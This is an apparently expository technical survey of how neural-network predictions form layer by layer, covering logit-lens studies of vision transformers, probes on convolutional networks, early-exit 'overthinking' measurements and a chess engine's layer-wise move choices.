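A wrong prediction can still have a high score. If 50 wrong classes have higher logits than the correct one, the score is 1 − 50/1,000 = 0.95. If this happened for every picture, the network would have a mean identifiability of 0.95 and an accuracy of zero. Another network could reach the same mean with 50% accuracy by ranking the correct class first for half of the pictures and 101st for the rest. For this reason, Vilas and colleagues also report the identifiability rate, which counts only scores of exactly 1.

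The scores are also hard to compare between datasets, because ranking the correct class second scores 0.999 with 1,000 classes, 0.9 with ten and 0.5 with two. Top-10 accuracy, the share of inputs for which the correct class is among the ten highest-ranked, is easier to interpret. On the blurred photographs, the vision transformer of Gao and colleagues ranked the correct class in the top ten for 90.3% of pictures before fine-tuning, and first for 64.9%.

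### The depth at which a single answer appears

Accuracy can stay level from one layer to the next while the set of correctly classified inputs changes. To see this, researchers follow the top answer for each input. Here are four pictures of cats in an imaginary network with six layers:

| Picture | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | First correct layer | Saturation layer |
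|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | 2 | 2 |
| B | cat | dog | fox | cat | cat | cat | 1 | 4 |
| C | dog | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | 2 | 4 |
| D | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | none | 1 |

Accuracy is 50% from layer 2 onwards, but at layer 4 the network loses picture C and regains picture B.

The first correct layer is the earliest one whose top answer is the true class, even if later layers give a different answer. It can be low by luck. For example, if every layer labels every patient healthy, the first correct layer is layer 1 for all the healthy patients, although the network has learned nothing about them.

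The saturation layer is the earliest layer after which the top answer stays the same. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from earlier work on language models and applies it to a 24-layer vision transformer, among other networks. It counts an answer as saturated only if it is settled before the last layer. Saturation does not involve the true label, so the researchers could run an ImageNet classifier on pictures from CIFAR-10, which has its own ten classes. In the table, picture D saturates first, although the network gets it wrong throughout. Lioubashevski and colleagues also observed saturation in an untrained language model with random weights, so early saturation alone does not show that a network has learned to reach its answers early.

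*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced prediction depth for image classifiers. At each layer, a nearest-neighbour probe finds the 30 training images whose hidden states are closest to the input image's and predicts the most common class among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which all the probes agree with the network's final answer, or 0 if they agree from the raw pixels onwards. Because the probes don't use the output head, they work at every stage of a convolutional network, including those where the hidden states have the wrong shape for the head.

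Baldock and colleagues considered using the true class as the target, but this would have required a separate rule for pictures that the network gets wrong. They also considered replacing nearest neighbours with logistic regression, but in one of their networks it separated all the training pictures perfectly after the first convolution, so it would have shown hardly any difference in depth between them. Prediction depth, like the saturation layer, depends on the network's final answer, so one can calculate it only after running the whole network.

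For a whole dataset, one can plot two curves across the layers: the share of inputs that each layer gets right, and the share that it or any earlier layer gets right. Sandmann and colleagues do this for chess puzzles and add a third curve for the puzzles that each layer is the first to solve. Kaya and colleagues call the second share cumulative accuracy and include the network's final answer in it. For the four cats, cumulative accuracy is 75% and final accuracy is 50%. The difference is picture C, which the network got right at an earlier layer but wrong at the end. Cumulative accuracy cannot fall with depth, and even random guessing raises it. With two classes, six independent coin-toss guesses include at least one correct answer 98% of the time, so the measure is much less informative with two classes than with 1,000.

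### Averaging only over the successes

Picture D has no first correct layer, so it is unclear how to include it in an average. Gao and colleagues average only over inputs that the model classifies correctly at some layer. This can leave out a large part of the data: in one of Kaya and colleagues' networks, 25% of the test pictures had no correct answer at any of the measured points. It can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose three versions of a network classify the same 100 pictures:

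| Version | First correct at layer 6 | At layer 10 | At layer 12 | Never correct | Average first correct layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 7.3 |
| Improved | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8.5 |
| Damaged | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 6.0 |

The improved version gets every picture right that the original does, at the same layers, plus 20 harder ones that make its average layer later. The damaged version appears to be the fastest because it no longer gets the difficult pictures right, so they are left out of its average.

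Gao and colleagues used this average to compare a vision transformer before and after fine-tuning on corrupted photographs, and found that the fine-tuned versions reached the correct class earlier. These versions were also more accurate, so their averages probably include additional pictures. The comparison understates the real effect if those are mostly difficult pictures with late answers, and overstates it if they include many lucky early guesses. Comparing only the pictures that both models get right at some layer would remove this uncertainty. So would taking the median over all pictures and treating "never" as later than the last layer. In the table, that median is layer 10 for both the original and the improved version, and "never" for the damaged one.

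Saturation layers can have the same problem. Lioubashevski and colleagues keep only inputs that saturate within the first 85% of the layers, which makes sense because they want to study what happens afterwards. But in a 24-layer network, this excludes every picture whose top answer still changes after layer 20, so an average saturation layer calculated from the remaining pictures would be too early.

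### What "usable" can mean

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats ranking, classification and calibration as separate aspects of performance, and a network can reach them at different depths. Suppose the eight cases from before go through a 12-layer network. Layer 4 gives the original probabilities, layer 8 has added 1.1 to the log-odds, and layer 12 has multiplied the result by ten:

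| Layer | ROC AUC | Balanced accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.325 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

A bank that only wants to check its riskiest loans first could use layer 4. It would need layer 8 to approve loans automatically at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and layer 12 to set interest rates from the predicted risk.

A layer can also be well calibrated before it can rank patients. If 10% of patients are ill, a layer that gives every patient a 10% probability of illness has an ECE of zero, because it labels everyone healthy with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its ROC AUC is 0.5. If later layers begin to separate the ill from the healthy but exaggerate the differences, the ranking improves and the calibration gets worse.

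## Vision transformers: the predicted class after each block

In 2023, Vilas and colleagues were the first to apply the logit lens systematically to image transformers. In each of seven networks, they applied the unchanged class matrix to the class token and every image patch after every block. Three of the networks were the standard models ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which have 12 blocks and patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, and ViT-L/16, which has 24 blocks. The other four were a version pretrained with better labels (MIIL), one with an extra module that brings intermediate vectors closer to the classes (Refinement), one whose head receives the average of the patches instead of the class token (GAP, for global average pooling), and one fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They tested the networks on five random pictures per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet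 with outlines of the labelled objects.

### What the patches predict

After the last block, the correct class came first for more than half of the patches in every network:

| Network | Patches with the correct class first | Pictures with at least one such patch | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
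| MIIL | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
| Refinement | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| GAP | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.35% | – | – |

A random guess among 1,000 classes would be right for 0.1% of patches. There was no obvious reason to expect the standard networks to do so much better, because their heads receive only the class token. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, point out that the patches leaving the last block of such a network get no gradient from the loss. Training therefore did not reward them for matching the head.

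GAP has the lowest rate, even though it is the only one of these networks whose head normally reads the patches. This can happen because only the average of the patches has to be right. Suppose one patch has logits of 3 for "cat", 4 for "car" and 0 for "bus", and another has 3, 0 and 4. Neither patch has its highest logit for "cat", but their average is 3, 2 and 2, so the network predicts "cat".

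The third column of the table is higher than the accuracy in every row. In ViT-B/32, at least three quarters of the pictures that the network got wrong had a patch whose top-ranked class was correct. Chance doesn't explain this, because 49 independent random guesses, one per patch, would include the correct class for only 5% of pictures. But this doesn't provide a better classifier, since one would need to know which patch to use. Many ImageNet photographs show several things, and a patch's top class may simply match the one that was labelled.

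The mean identifiability of the correct class (the rank-based score between 0 and 1) rose across the blocks for both the class token and the patches in all seven networks. The patches varied more than the class token. Because these are mean ranks and not accuracies, the curves show the correct class gradually moving up the ranking more than they show a depth at which one could stop.

### Where the patches get the class from

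Vilas and colleagues then set the attention from each patch to every other patch in ViT-B/32 to zero. The share of patches with the correct class ranked first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is practically chance. When they cut the attention between the patches and the class token instead, the share did not change. So the patches depend on each other and don't copy the answer from the class token. The first drop may overstate this dependence, because cutting so much attention also gives the later blocks inputs unlike any from training.

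The object outlines in ImageNet-S made it possible to separate object patches from background patches. Patches on the object, such as a zebra's stripes, generally reached the correct class earlier and more often than patches on the background, such as grass. In the deeper blocks, however, the background patches also scored highly.

They may have picked the class up from the object through attention, or the network may associate the background itself with the class. To test this, Vilas and colleagues removed one group of patches from the input and looked at the other group after the last block:

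| Patches examined | Correct class first, whole picture | Correct class first, other group removed |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| On the background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

Both explanations seem to be partly right. Considerably fewer background patches predicted the object's class once the object was gone, but more than a third still did. A patch that predicts "zebra" is therefore weak evidence of a zebra at that spot, or even in the picture.

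Each block has an attention step and a feed-forward step (a small network that processes each vector separately), and the class matrix can be applied to the output of either. Vilas and colleagues counted how often the correct class had a higher logit in a step's output than in its input. Attention did better than chance at some depths in every network. The benefit was usually largest for the class token, which receives information about the picture only through attention. The feed-forward steps did better than chance only around the second-to-last block, except in GAP.

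That timing fits the architecture. In a standard network, patches can last affect the answer when the class token attends to them in the last block, so any changes the feed-forward step then makes to the patches can't affect it. In GAP, those changes can affect the answer, and the feed-forward step had its largest influence in the last block.

Classes can also be found in the weights. Each hidden unit of a feed-forward step responds to some pattern and then adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, and the class matrix shows which classes that vector favours. One unit in block 11 of ViT-B/32 favoured racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. Another favoured three kinds of spider, the harvestman and the spider web. Some groups are less consistent, such as guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster and catamaran for a unit in ViT-B/16. The late feed-forward steps contained vectors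 that matched single classes more closely than any in the attention steps. Attention began making changes earlier, and its changes were weaker but affected more patches. In every network except GAP, the most active units in the second-to-last feed-forward step favoured the correct class more often when the final answer was right.

The same projection can be used to map the parts of an image that support a class. Vilas and colleagues computed the loss of the class token's prediction after a given block, then the gradient of that loss with respect to the class token's attention to each patch. The gradient estimates how much the prediction would improve if the class token attended more to that patch. They added the maps for all blocks and ranked the patches by the total. Removing up to 60% of the patches, lowest-ranked first, left the accuracy of ViT-B/32 unchanged or slightly better. An established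 method that works back from the final output did marginally better in the same kind of test, but it produces a single map for the whole network rather than one for each block.

### Networks with inverted patch maps

It would be easy to conclude that patches in an image transformer generally point to the class of the object they show. Schaffer and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 25 trained classifiers. For each picture they averaged the logit of the correct class over the patches on the object and over the patches on the background, usually just before the last block. They then counted the pictures in which the object had the higher average. For 19 of the 25 networks this share was above two thirds, and mostly above 95%. For two it was near one half, and for four the background nearly always won:

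| Network | Pictures in which the object scores higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |

DeiT is a family of transformers with a different training recipe, and DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images before it received a classification head. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The inverted networks are about as accurate as the others. Differences in vector length don't explain the result, because it remained when Schaffer and colleagues compared only the vectors' directions.

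They also proved, for a small one-block transformer, that the same optimal predictions are compatible with normal, inverted or uninformative maps. An inverted map can arise if the attention step reverses the sign of everything it passes to the class token and the signs of the head's rows are reversed too. The two reversals cancel in the network's answer, but a patch's own vector, put straight into the head, undergoes only the second, so the object gets the lowest score. The training loss is the same with or without the two reversals, so it cannot favour one arrangement over the other. In experiments with artificial pictures, retraining with a different random seed sometimes changed the type of map.

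This limits how far the patch results of Vilas and colleagues generalise, but doesn't overturn them. ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and MIIL models all scored above 97% in the new test. In ViT-B/16, the object and the background scored about the same in the early blocks and separated gradually, which also agrees with the earlier study. Anyone using patch predictions from another network would have to check that network first. Predictions from the class token should be safer, because residual connections carry its earlier states directly into the vector that the head classifies, whereas a patch affects that vector only through attention.

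### The order in which the top classes settle

Lioubashevski and colleagues used only the class token and asked what the remaining blocks do once the top class has stopped changing. They extended the idea of a saturation layer to the second through fifth places of the ranking. Each place saturates at the layer after which the same class always occupies it. They then checked whether the places saturate in order.

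Their measure is a strict version of Kendall's τ,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of places that settle in the right order and D is the number that don't, including ties. If the five places of some picture settle at layers 14, 17, 17, 20 and 19, eight of the ten pairs are in order, one is tied and one is reversed, so τ is 0.6.

For ViT-L/16 and 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, the average τ was 0.149, which corresponds to about 57% of pairs in the right order, and τ was above zero for 58.94% of the pictures. This is only a weak tendency, but it is clearly more than chance, since ties count against it and randomly shuffling the layers never produced so high an average.

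The network kept its ImageNet head, so it predicted ImageNet classes. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes, such as dog, deer and ship, and its pictures are only 32 pixels wide. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, so the top five predictions for a dog may all be breeds. It has no deer class, so no prediction for a deer can be right. The experiment therefore shows when the network's ranking stops changing on unfamiliar pictures, but not whether an early answer is correct or at what depth the ranking would settle on ImageNet pictures.

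Lioubashevski and colleagues explain this order as a series of separate tasks, in which the network determines the top-ranked class, then the second, and so on. In support, they trained a classifier to predict from the hidden state which rank the network was determining, and it was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They also took a hidden state from one picture after its top class had settled and inserted it into the next layer for another picture with the same final prediction. The second picture's top class then often settled at once, while states from before the settling point almost never had this effect.

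The insertion experiment is weaker evidence for a switch than it may seem, because the inserted state already had the right class on top and later blocks were unlikely to change it often. The order may also have a simpler explanation. If the top logit is usually well ahead and the lower ones are close together, small late updates will reshuffle the lower ranks without changing the first. This would also help explain why a weaker form of the same order appeared in a language model with random weights. Under either explanation, the blocks after saturation still change the ranking below the top class, and therefore the probabilities.

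### Fine-tuning on blurred and noisy photographs

The depth at which the right answer appears can change with further training. In their 2026 study, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 separately on photographs with three strengths of Gaussian blur and three strengths of Gaussian noise, using 10,000 pictures each time. They tested the results on 1,000 new ones. These are the figures for blurred pictures:

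| Network | Accuracy | Correct class in the top ten | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9% | 90.3% | 0.054 |
| Fine-tuned, blur 1 | 72.5% | 94.1% | 0.046 |
| Fine-tuned, blur 2 | 74.4% | 95.3% | 0.054 |
| Fine-tuned, blur 4 | 75.3% | 95.4% | 0.055 |

Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points, mostly on pictures for which the original network already ranked the correct class in its top ten. Fine-tuning on either blur or noise barely improved accuracy on the other, and accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed.

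The fine-tuned networks also reached the correct class at an earlier layer on average, more clearly for blur than for noise, but that average leaves out the pictures that a network never gets right. Gao and colleagues also averaged the probability of the correct class at each layer over all pictures, which avoids this problem. These averages started out about the same, but in the middle to late layers they were higher for the networks trained on the strongest distortion. This supports the claim that the fine-tuned networks reach the correct answer earlier, although a higher average probability can also come from greater confidence in answers that were already correct.

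The ECE barely changed between the first and last rows. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so average confidence must have been between 59.5% and 70.3% before fine-tuning and between 69.8% and 80.8% after it. Confidence seems to have risen about as much as accuracy. These numbers are for the final output only, so an early layer could have become much better or worse calibrated without changing them.

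### New classifiers after each block

Most layer-by-layer accuracy figures published since 2025 come from probes, which, unlike the logit lens, can be trained for classes that the original head doesn't have. The results depend heavily on how similar the pictures are to the training data.

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, fitted a logistic regression to the class token after each block of an 86-million-parameter ViT pretrained on ImageNet. They used 11 image datasets, including flowers, sketches and distorted versions of CIFAR-10. As the images became less like those from pretraining, the last blocks did worse relative to the middle ones. When they fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset before fitting the regressions, the last blocks did best on every dataset.

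They had no direct measure of similarity to ImageNet, so they ordered the datasets by the network's accuracy after fine-tuning. "Unfamiliar" may therefore partly mean "difficult". Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) dealt with this better later in the year, in a larger study called *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They ran nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision models and 18 datasets, this time averaging the patches. In one experiment they trained the probes on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on distorted ones. The stronger the distortion, the earlier in the network the most accurate probe was.

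Choosing where to probe could improve accuracy moderately. For a ViT with 307 million parameters, probes on the last block's output had an average accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 70.4% for probes at the best location for each dataset. The second figure is optimistic because Odonnat and colleagues chose the location by its accuracy on the test pictures. Over all models, choosing the best block recovered about 32% of the gain, and the rest required reading from inside a block, most often from the hidden units of the feed-forward step.

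In these studies, fine-tuning moved the best probe to the end of the network, while in the study by Gao and colleagues it moved the first correct prediction towards the beginning. These findings are compatible, because a fine-tuned network can predict the correct class for many images at an earlier block and still become more accurate up to its last block.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports similar measurements for a model with seven billion parameters. Linear classifiers on ImageNet and two related test sets improved smoothly from layer to layer. Estimating depth in a scene, tracking objects and matching points on three-dimensional objects worked best around layer 32, but only slightly better than at the last layer. In the 307-million-parameter version, Odonnat and colleagues found that classification also worked better at intermediate layers than at the last one on Quickdraw, a collection of quick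 line drawings. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that, across several architectures, classifiers on earlier layers often do better when the data changes.

A layer that is less accurate overall can still be right where the last one is wrong. Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Fusion*, trained a small network as a probe on the class token after each of the 12 blocks of a DINOv2 model, and did this for 16 datasets. On ImageNet, the last probe got 10,971 of 50,000 pictures wrong. At least one earlier probe was right for 18% of these. Most of the corrections came from late in the network:

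| Probe after block | ImageNet errors of the last probe that this probe gets right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 15 |
| 9 | 246 |
| 10 | 748 |
| 11 | 1,356 |

Always knowing which probe to trust would raise accuracy from 78.1% to 82.0%. The share of recoverable errors was highest, at 76%, on two other datasets, but one of them is STL-10, where the last probe had made only 29 errors. On a dataset with two classes the share was 69%, but random guessing would correct half of the errors there. Di Salvo and colleagues built a new head that reads several layers together, and it closed 45% of the average gap between using the best single layer and always choosing the right layer.

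### Pictures instead of class scores

All of these measurements reduce a hidden state to class scores. One could train probes for many other properties, such as colour, shape and position, but it is unclear which ones, or how many, would be needed. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) tries to recover more than class scores by turning the hidden state back into a picture.

This requires an image generator that normally starts from the output of a vision transformer. The paper uses Kandinsky 2.2, whose image encoder is a version of CLIP with 48 blocks. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions and has no fixed list of classes. An existing method, Diffusion Lens, sends an intermediate state through the final normalisation and straight to the generator, much as the logit lens sends it to the head. For the residual stream, the generated pictures began to resemble the input from about layer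 30. For single attention heads, the small units that make up an attention step, the method mostly produced pictures that were similar to each other and had little to do with the input.

The new method, Diffusion Steering Lens, isolates the contribution of one attention head. It runs the encoder on the real picture and on random noise, and records the head's outputs, x and x*. It then replaces the output in the noise run with

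x_new = x* + α(x − x*),

where α is 100. This strongly exaggerates whatever the real picture changed. All later attention heads and feed-forward steps keep the outputs they had for noise, so they cannot react to the change, and the generator draws the result.

The paper tests the pictures by switching heads off. Heads whose pictures looked like the input tended to matter more to the encoder's output, although switching some of them off had little effect, perhaps because other heads compensated. In a second test, the researchers pasted a flower over ImageNet photographs and had a separate vision-language model pick the heads whose pictures showed a flower. Switching these heads off moved the output back towards the output for the original photograph. This worked much better than switching off the same number of other heads at random, and nearly as well as a search that picked heads directly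 by their effect on the output.

These tests show that the pictures contain information about what the heads do. But the main experiments used only eight photographs and one encoder, and the method needs a generator trained for that encoder, which most image classifiers don't have. According to the paper, exaggerating an output may also change its content, and the generator can add details of its own. Accuracy can't be calculated from these pictures, so they can help explain what a layer represents but can't replace class scores for measuring when a prediction becomes usable.

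## Convolutional networks and a chess engine: answers found early and sometimes lost

Researchers tracked predictions through convolutional networks years before they did so in image transformers. The output head of most convolutional networks fits only the last stage, so researchers usually trained a new classifier for each layer.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, presented this as a general way to study neural networks. They compared the probes to thermometers, which one can put in many places without changing the temperature. In one experiment they fitted a probe after each of the 16 blocks of the 50-layer residual network. These are the errors on ImageNet validation pictures:

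| Stage | Error of the probe after each block |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 99% |
| 1 | 94%, 89%, 88% |
| 2 | 87%, 82%, 79%, 76% |
| 3 | 77%, 69%, 67%, 62%, 57%, 51% |
| 4 | 41%, 39%, 31% |

The error rose only once, by one percentage point, at the start of the third stage. But the first probe to label more than half of the pictures correctly was at block 14 of 16. Alain and Bengio pooled each filter's responses into a single number, so the early layers may contain more information than these figures show.

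It may seem odd that later layers do better. Each layer computes its output only from the previous one, so it cannot add information about the picture. Information theory expresses this for any chain X → Y → Z as

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the information that two variables share. What increases with depth is how easily a linear rule can extract the class. The loss depends only on the final output, so Alain and Bengio regard the steady improvement in the middle layers as a by-product of training.

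A probe can also do well on an untrained layer. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% while the network still had its random starting weights. Another experiment used a deliberately excessive network of 128 layers, with one long shortcut around the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed no useful signal passing through the bypassed half.

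### Rising accuracy and lost pictures

A steadily improving curve can hide many reversals. Here are ten pictures in an imaginary network with classifiers at four depths:

| Picture | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
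| 5 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 7 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Right at this depth or earlier | 40% | 60% | 70% | 90% |

Accuracy rises by ten points at every step, but pictures 4 and 6 go from right to wrong and make up two of the three final errors. The accuracy curve shows only the net change, the number of pictures gained minus the number lost.

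Later layers can overturn correct early answers because training lowers the average loss over all pictures, and every picture passes through the same weights. Suppose a late layer raises the logit for "aeroplane" whenever the background is plain blue. This corrects the prediction for many aeroplanes but also makes the network label a few birds as aeroplanes. Training keeps the change if it lowers the average loss.

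Jastrzębski and colleagues saw this trade-off in the last five blocks of a network with 54 residual blocks. They looked at borderline pictures, where shifting the probability by less than ten percentage points would change whether the answer was right. Each block corrected a considerable share of these, while the loss on pictures that were already correct got worse.

They then ran the last block 20 more times, with its output scaled down. Accuracy on the borderline test pictures rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such pictures, so the gain was roughly five in a test set of 10,000. Few predictions were still undecided at the end of this network, so larger losses of correct answers have to come from earlier layers or harder tasks.

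### Easy and difficult pictures

Baldock and colleagues studied which pictures need the later layers. They measured prediction depth in two convolutional networks and a fully connected one, on four datasets. A picture's prediction depth is the first layer from which all the nearest-neighbour probes agree with the final answer. The average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, and highest for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

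To see how stable the answers were, they trained 250 networks, each on a different random 90% of the pictures. Answers that settled early were more often correct, and the networks mostly agreed on them. But for some pictures, nearly every network settled early on the same wrong class.

Each picture was in the training data of some of these networks and not of others, so it had two average depths. Combining them gives four extreme types, shown here with the CIFAR-10 class "bird":

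| Depth when new to the network | Depth when in the training data | Examples | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Small garden birds | Right |
| Low | High | Birds in flight against a blue sky | Wrong, often "airplane" |
| High | Low | Ostriches | Wrong |
| High | High | Unclear photographs and rare kinds | Varies between networks |

For the 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that best fitted the ostrich type, a probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time and the complete network only 25%. Much of this gap probably comes from how the pictures were selected. A low depth in training means that early probes already put the picture in its labelled class, and a high depth for a new picture means that the answer was still changing in late layers. Together, the two conditions come close to selecting pictures whose answers go from right to wrong. The selection also uses the correct labels, so it can't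 be applied to a picture whose label is unknown.

In another experiment, Baldock and colleagues gave random labels to 40% of the training pictures. Probes on early layers still tended to place these pictures in their original classes, while those on later layers switched to the false labels the network had been trained on. The researchers don't conclude that the later layers should be cut off, and they warn that a lower prediction depth is not sufficient for good accuracy.

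### Overthinking

Kaya and colleagues measured how often networks reach a correct answer before the last layer, which they call overthinking, and how often the final answer is then wrong. Overthinking is wasteful if the final answer is still correct, since the remaining computation was unnecessary, and destructive if it is wrong.

They attached six internal classifiers to each of four convolutional networks, at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the total computation. Each classifier first shrinks every filter's grid to at most 4 × 4 positions, using a learned mixture of averages and maxima, and then applies one linear layer. In the main version they froze the original network and trained only the classifiers, for 25 passes through the data, so the network's own answers did not change.

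Their detailed example is VGG-16, a network without residual connections, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. The network is right for 59% of the test pictures. This is where the correct answer first appeared:

| Classifier | Computation used | Pictures first answered correctly here | Of these, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 24% | 3% |
| 2 | 30% | 15% | 4% |
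| 3 | 45% | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| 5 | 75% | 8% | 3% |
| 6 | 90% | 4% | 1% |
| Final | 100% | 4% | – |
| None | 100% | 25% | 25% |

Percentages in the last two columns are shares of the whole test set. The last column adds up to 41%, the network's error rate. At least one internal classifier had been right on 16 of those 41 percentage points, or about 39% of the errors. If the network could stop at the first correct answer for every picture, it would need 57% of the full computation on average. This average weights each row's computation by its share of pictures and counts pictures that never get a correct answer at 100%.

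The results for the three datasets were:

| Dataset | Classes | Correct before the final classifier | Computation saved by ideal stopping | Right earlier, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 73% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 81% | 55% | 13% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 69% | 40% | 14% |

On harder tasks, the networks could save less computation and lost more correct answers. On CIFAR-10 they lost the correct answer for only 4% of the pictures, but they make few errors there, so these pictures were a large part of the errors. Across all the networks and tasks, up to half of the final errors were on pictures that the network had classified correctly at an earlier layer.

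These figures are upper limits, because ideal stopping requires knowing the correct answer. They also include some lucky guesses, as any cumulative count does. The internal classifiers learned from the true labels, so a lost answer may be one that the network's own head could not have produced at the depth where the classifier found it.

Other results show more directly that later processing sometimes does harm. VGG-16's sixth internal classifier labelled 59.3% of the pictures correctly, compared with 58.6% for the complete network. In the other three networks, the final classifier was the most accurate. Kaya and colleagues also found 46 pictures that only VGG-16's first classifier got right, about 1% of the network's errors. The complete network labelled one picture of a banana "ice cream". A map of the areas that influenced each classifier showed that the first responded to the banana's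 overall shape and the final one to the exposed top of the fruit.

They also tested a deliberate version of the problem, using a network that an attacker had trained to answer "dog" whenever a picture has a small white square in one corner. The attack mostly took effect in the last part of the network. On pictures with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the complete network 12%.

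Disagreement between the classifiers can serve as a warning. For each picture, Kaya and colleagues added up the differences between the final probabilities and those of each internal classifier:

D = Σᵢ Σ_c |p_final(c) − pᵢ(c)|,

where i runs over the internal classifiers and c over the classes. They then rescaled D by its mean and standard deviation on the training pictures. It averaged −0.29 for correct answers and 0.71 for wrong ones. Only 5.5% of the wrong answers had a lower D than the average correct answer. By comparison, 24% of the wrong answers had a higher final confidence than the average correct answer, so D missed fewer errors than confidence did.

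### Chess moves that the last layer discards

The chess study by Sandmann and colleagues avoids one of these uncertainties because it uses the network's own head at every depth. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a search through possible continuations. The network's policy head gives each legal move a probability, which guides the search, and training pushes these probabilities towards the share of the search spent on each move. The network plays well even without the search.

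The researchers applied the logit lens, adapted to Leela's normalisations, to the input and to each layer, and played the resulting players against each other. Each pair played 400 games from 200 standard openings, always choosing the most probable move. The players also faced other chess programs on the website Lichess. Both columns below are Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. Layers are numbered from 0, so the complete network, which has 15 layers, ends with layer 14.

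| Prediction taken after | Tournament | Lichess, rapid games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Complete network | 2268 | 2237 |

Playing strength rose quickly up to layer 5, hardly changed until about layer 11 and then more than doubled. The last layer alone added about 600 points. The move ranking had little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12, while the entropy stayed roughly constant. So the later layers mostly reorder the moves rather than increase confidence in an existing preference.

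One puzzle shows how irregular this can be. The winning move is a knight sacrifice, and the two main alternatives are a check with the queen and a rook move:

| After layer | Knight sacrifice | Queen check | Rook move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| 9 | 19% | 49% | 9% |
| 11 | 39% | 22% | 28% |
| 12 | 28% | 3% | 52% |
| 13 | 49% | 2% | 10% |
| Complete network | 88% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The correct move ranked first, lost that rank twice and was the network's final choice. In other puzzles, the correct move lost first place and did not regain it. Sandmann and colleagues tested 10,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one clearly winning line, and counted a puzzle as solved if a layer found all of the player's moves or reached checkmate. The solve rate rose with depth in much the same three phases as playing strength, and the complete network solved 88.6% of the puzzles. Their figures imply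 that at least one earlier layer had solved about 450 of the 1,140 puzzles that the complete network failed, or 40%, which is close to the share in the VGG-16 example.

They call these forgotten puzzles and found them in several other Leela networks. Of the forgotten puzzles, 57% involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. They then collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. The complete network chose a quiet move in 68.3% of these, although the correct first move was usually a check or a capture. In 63.4% of them, the solution remained after the last attention step, and the final feed-forward step removed it.

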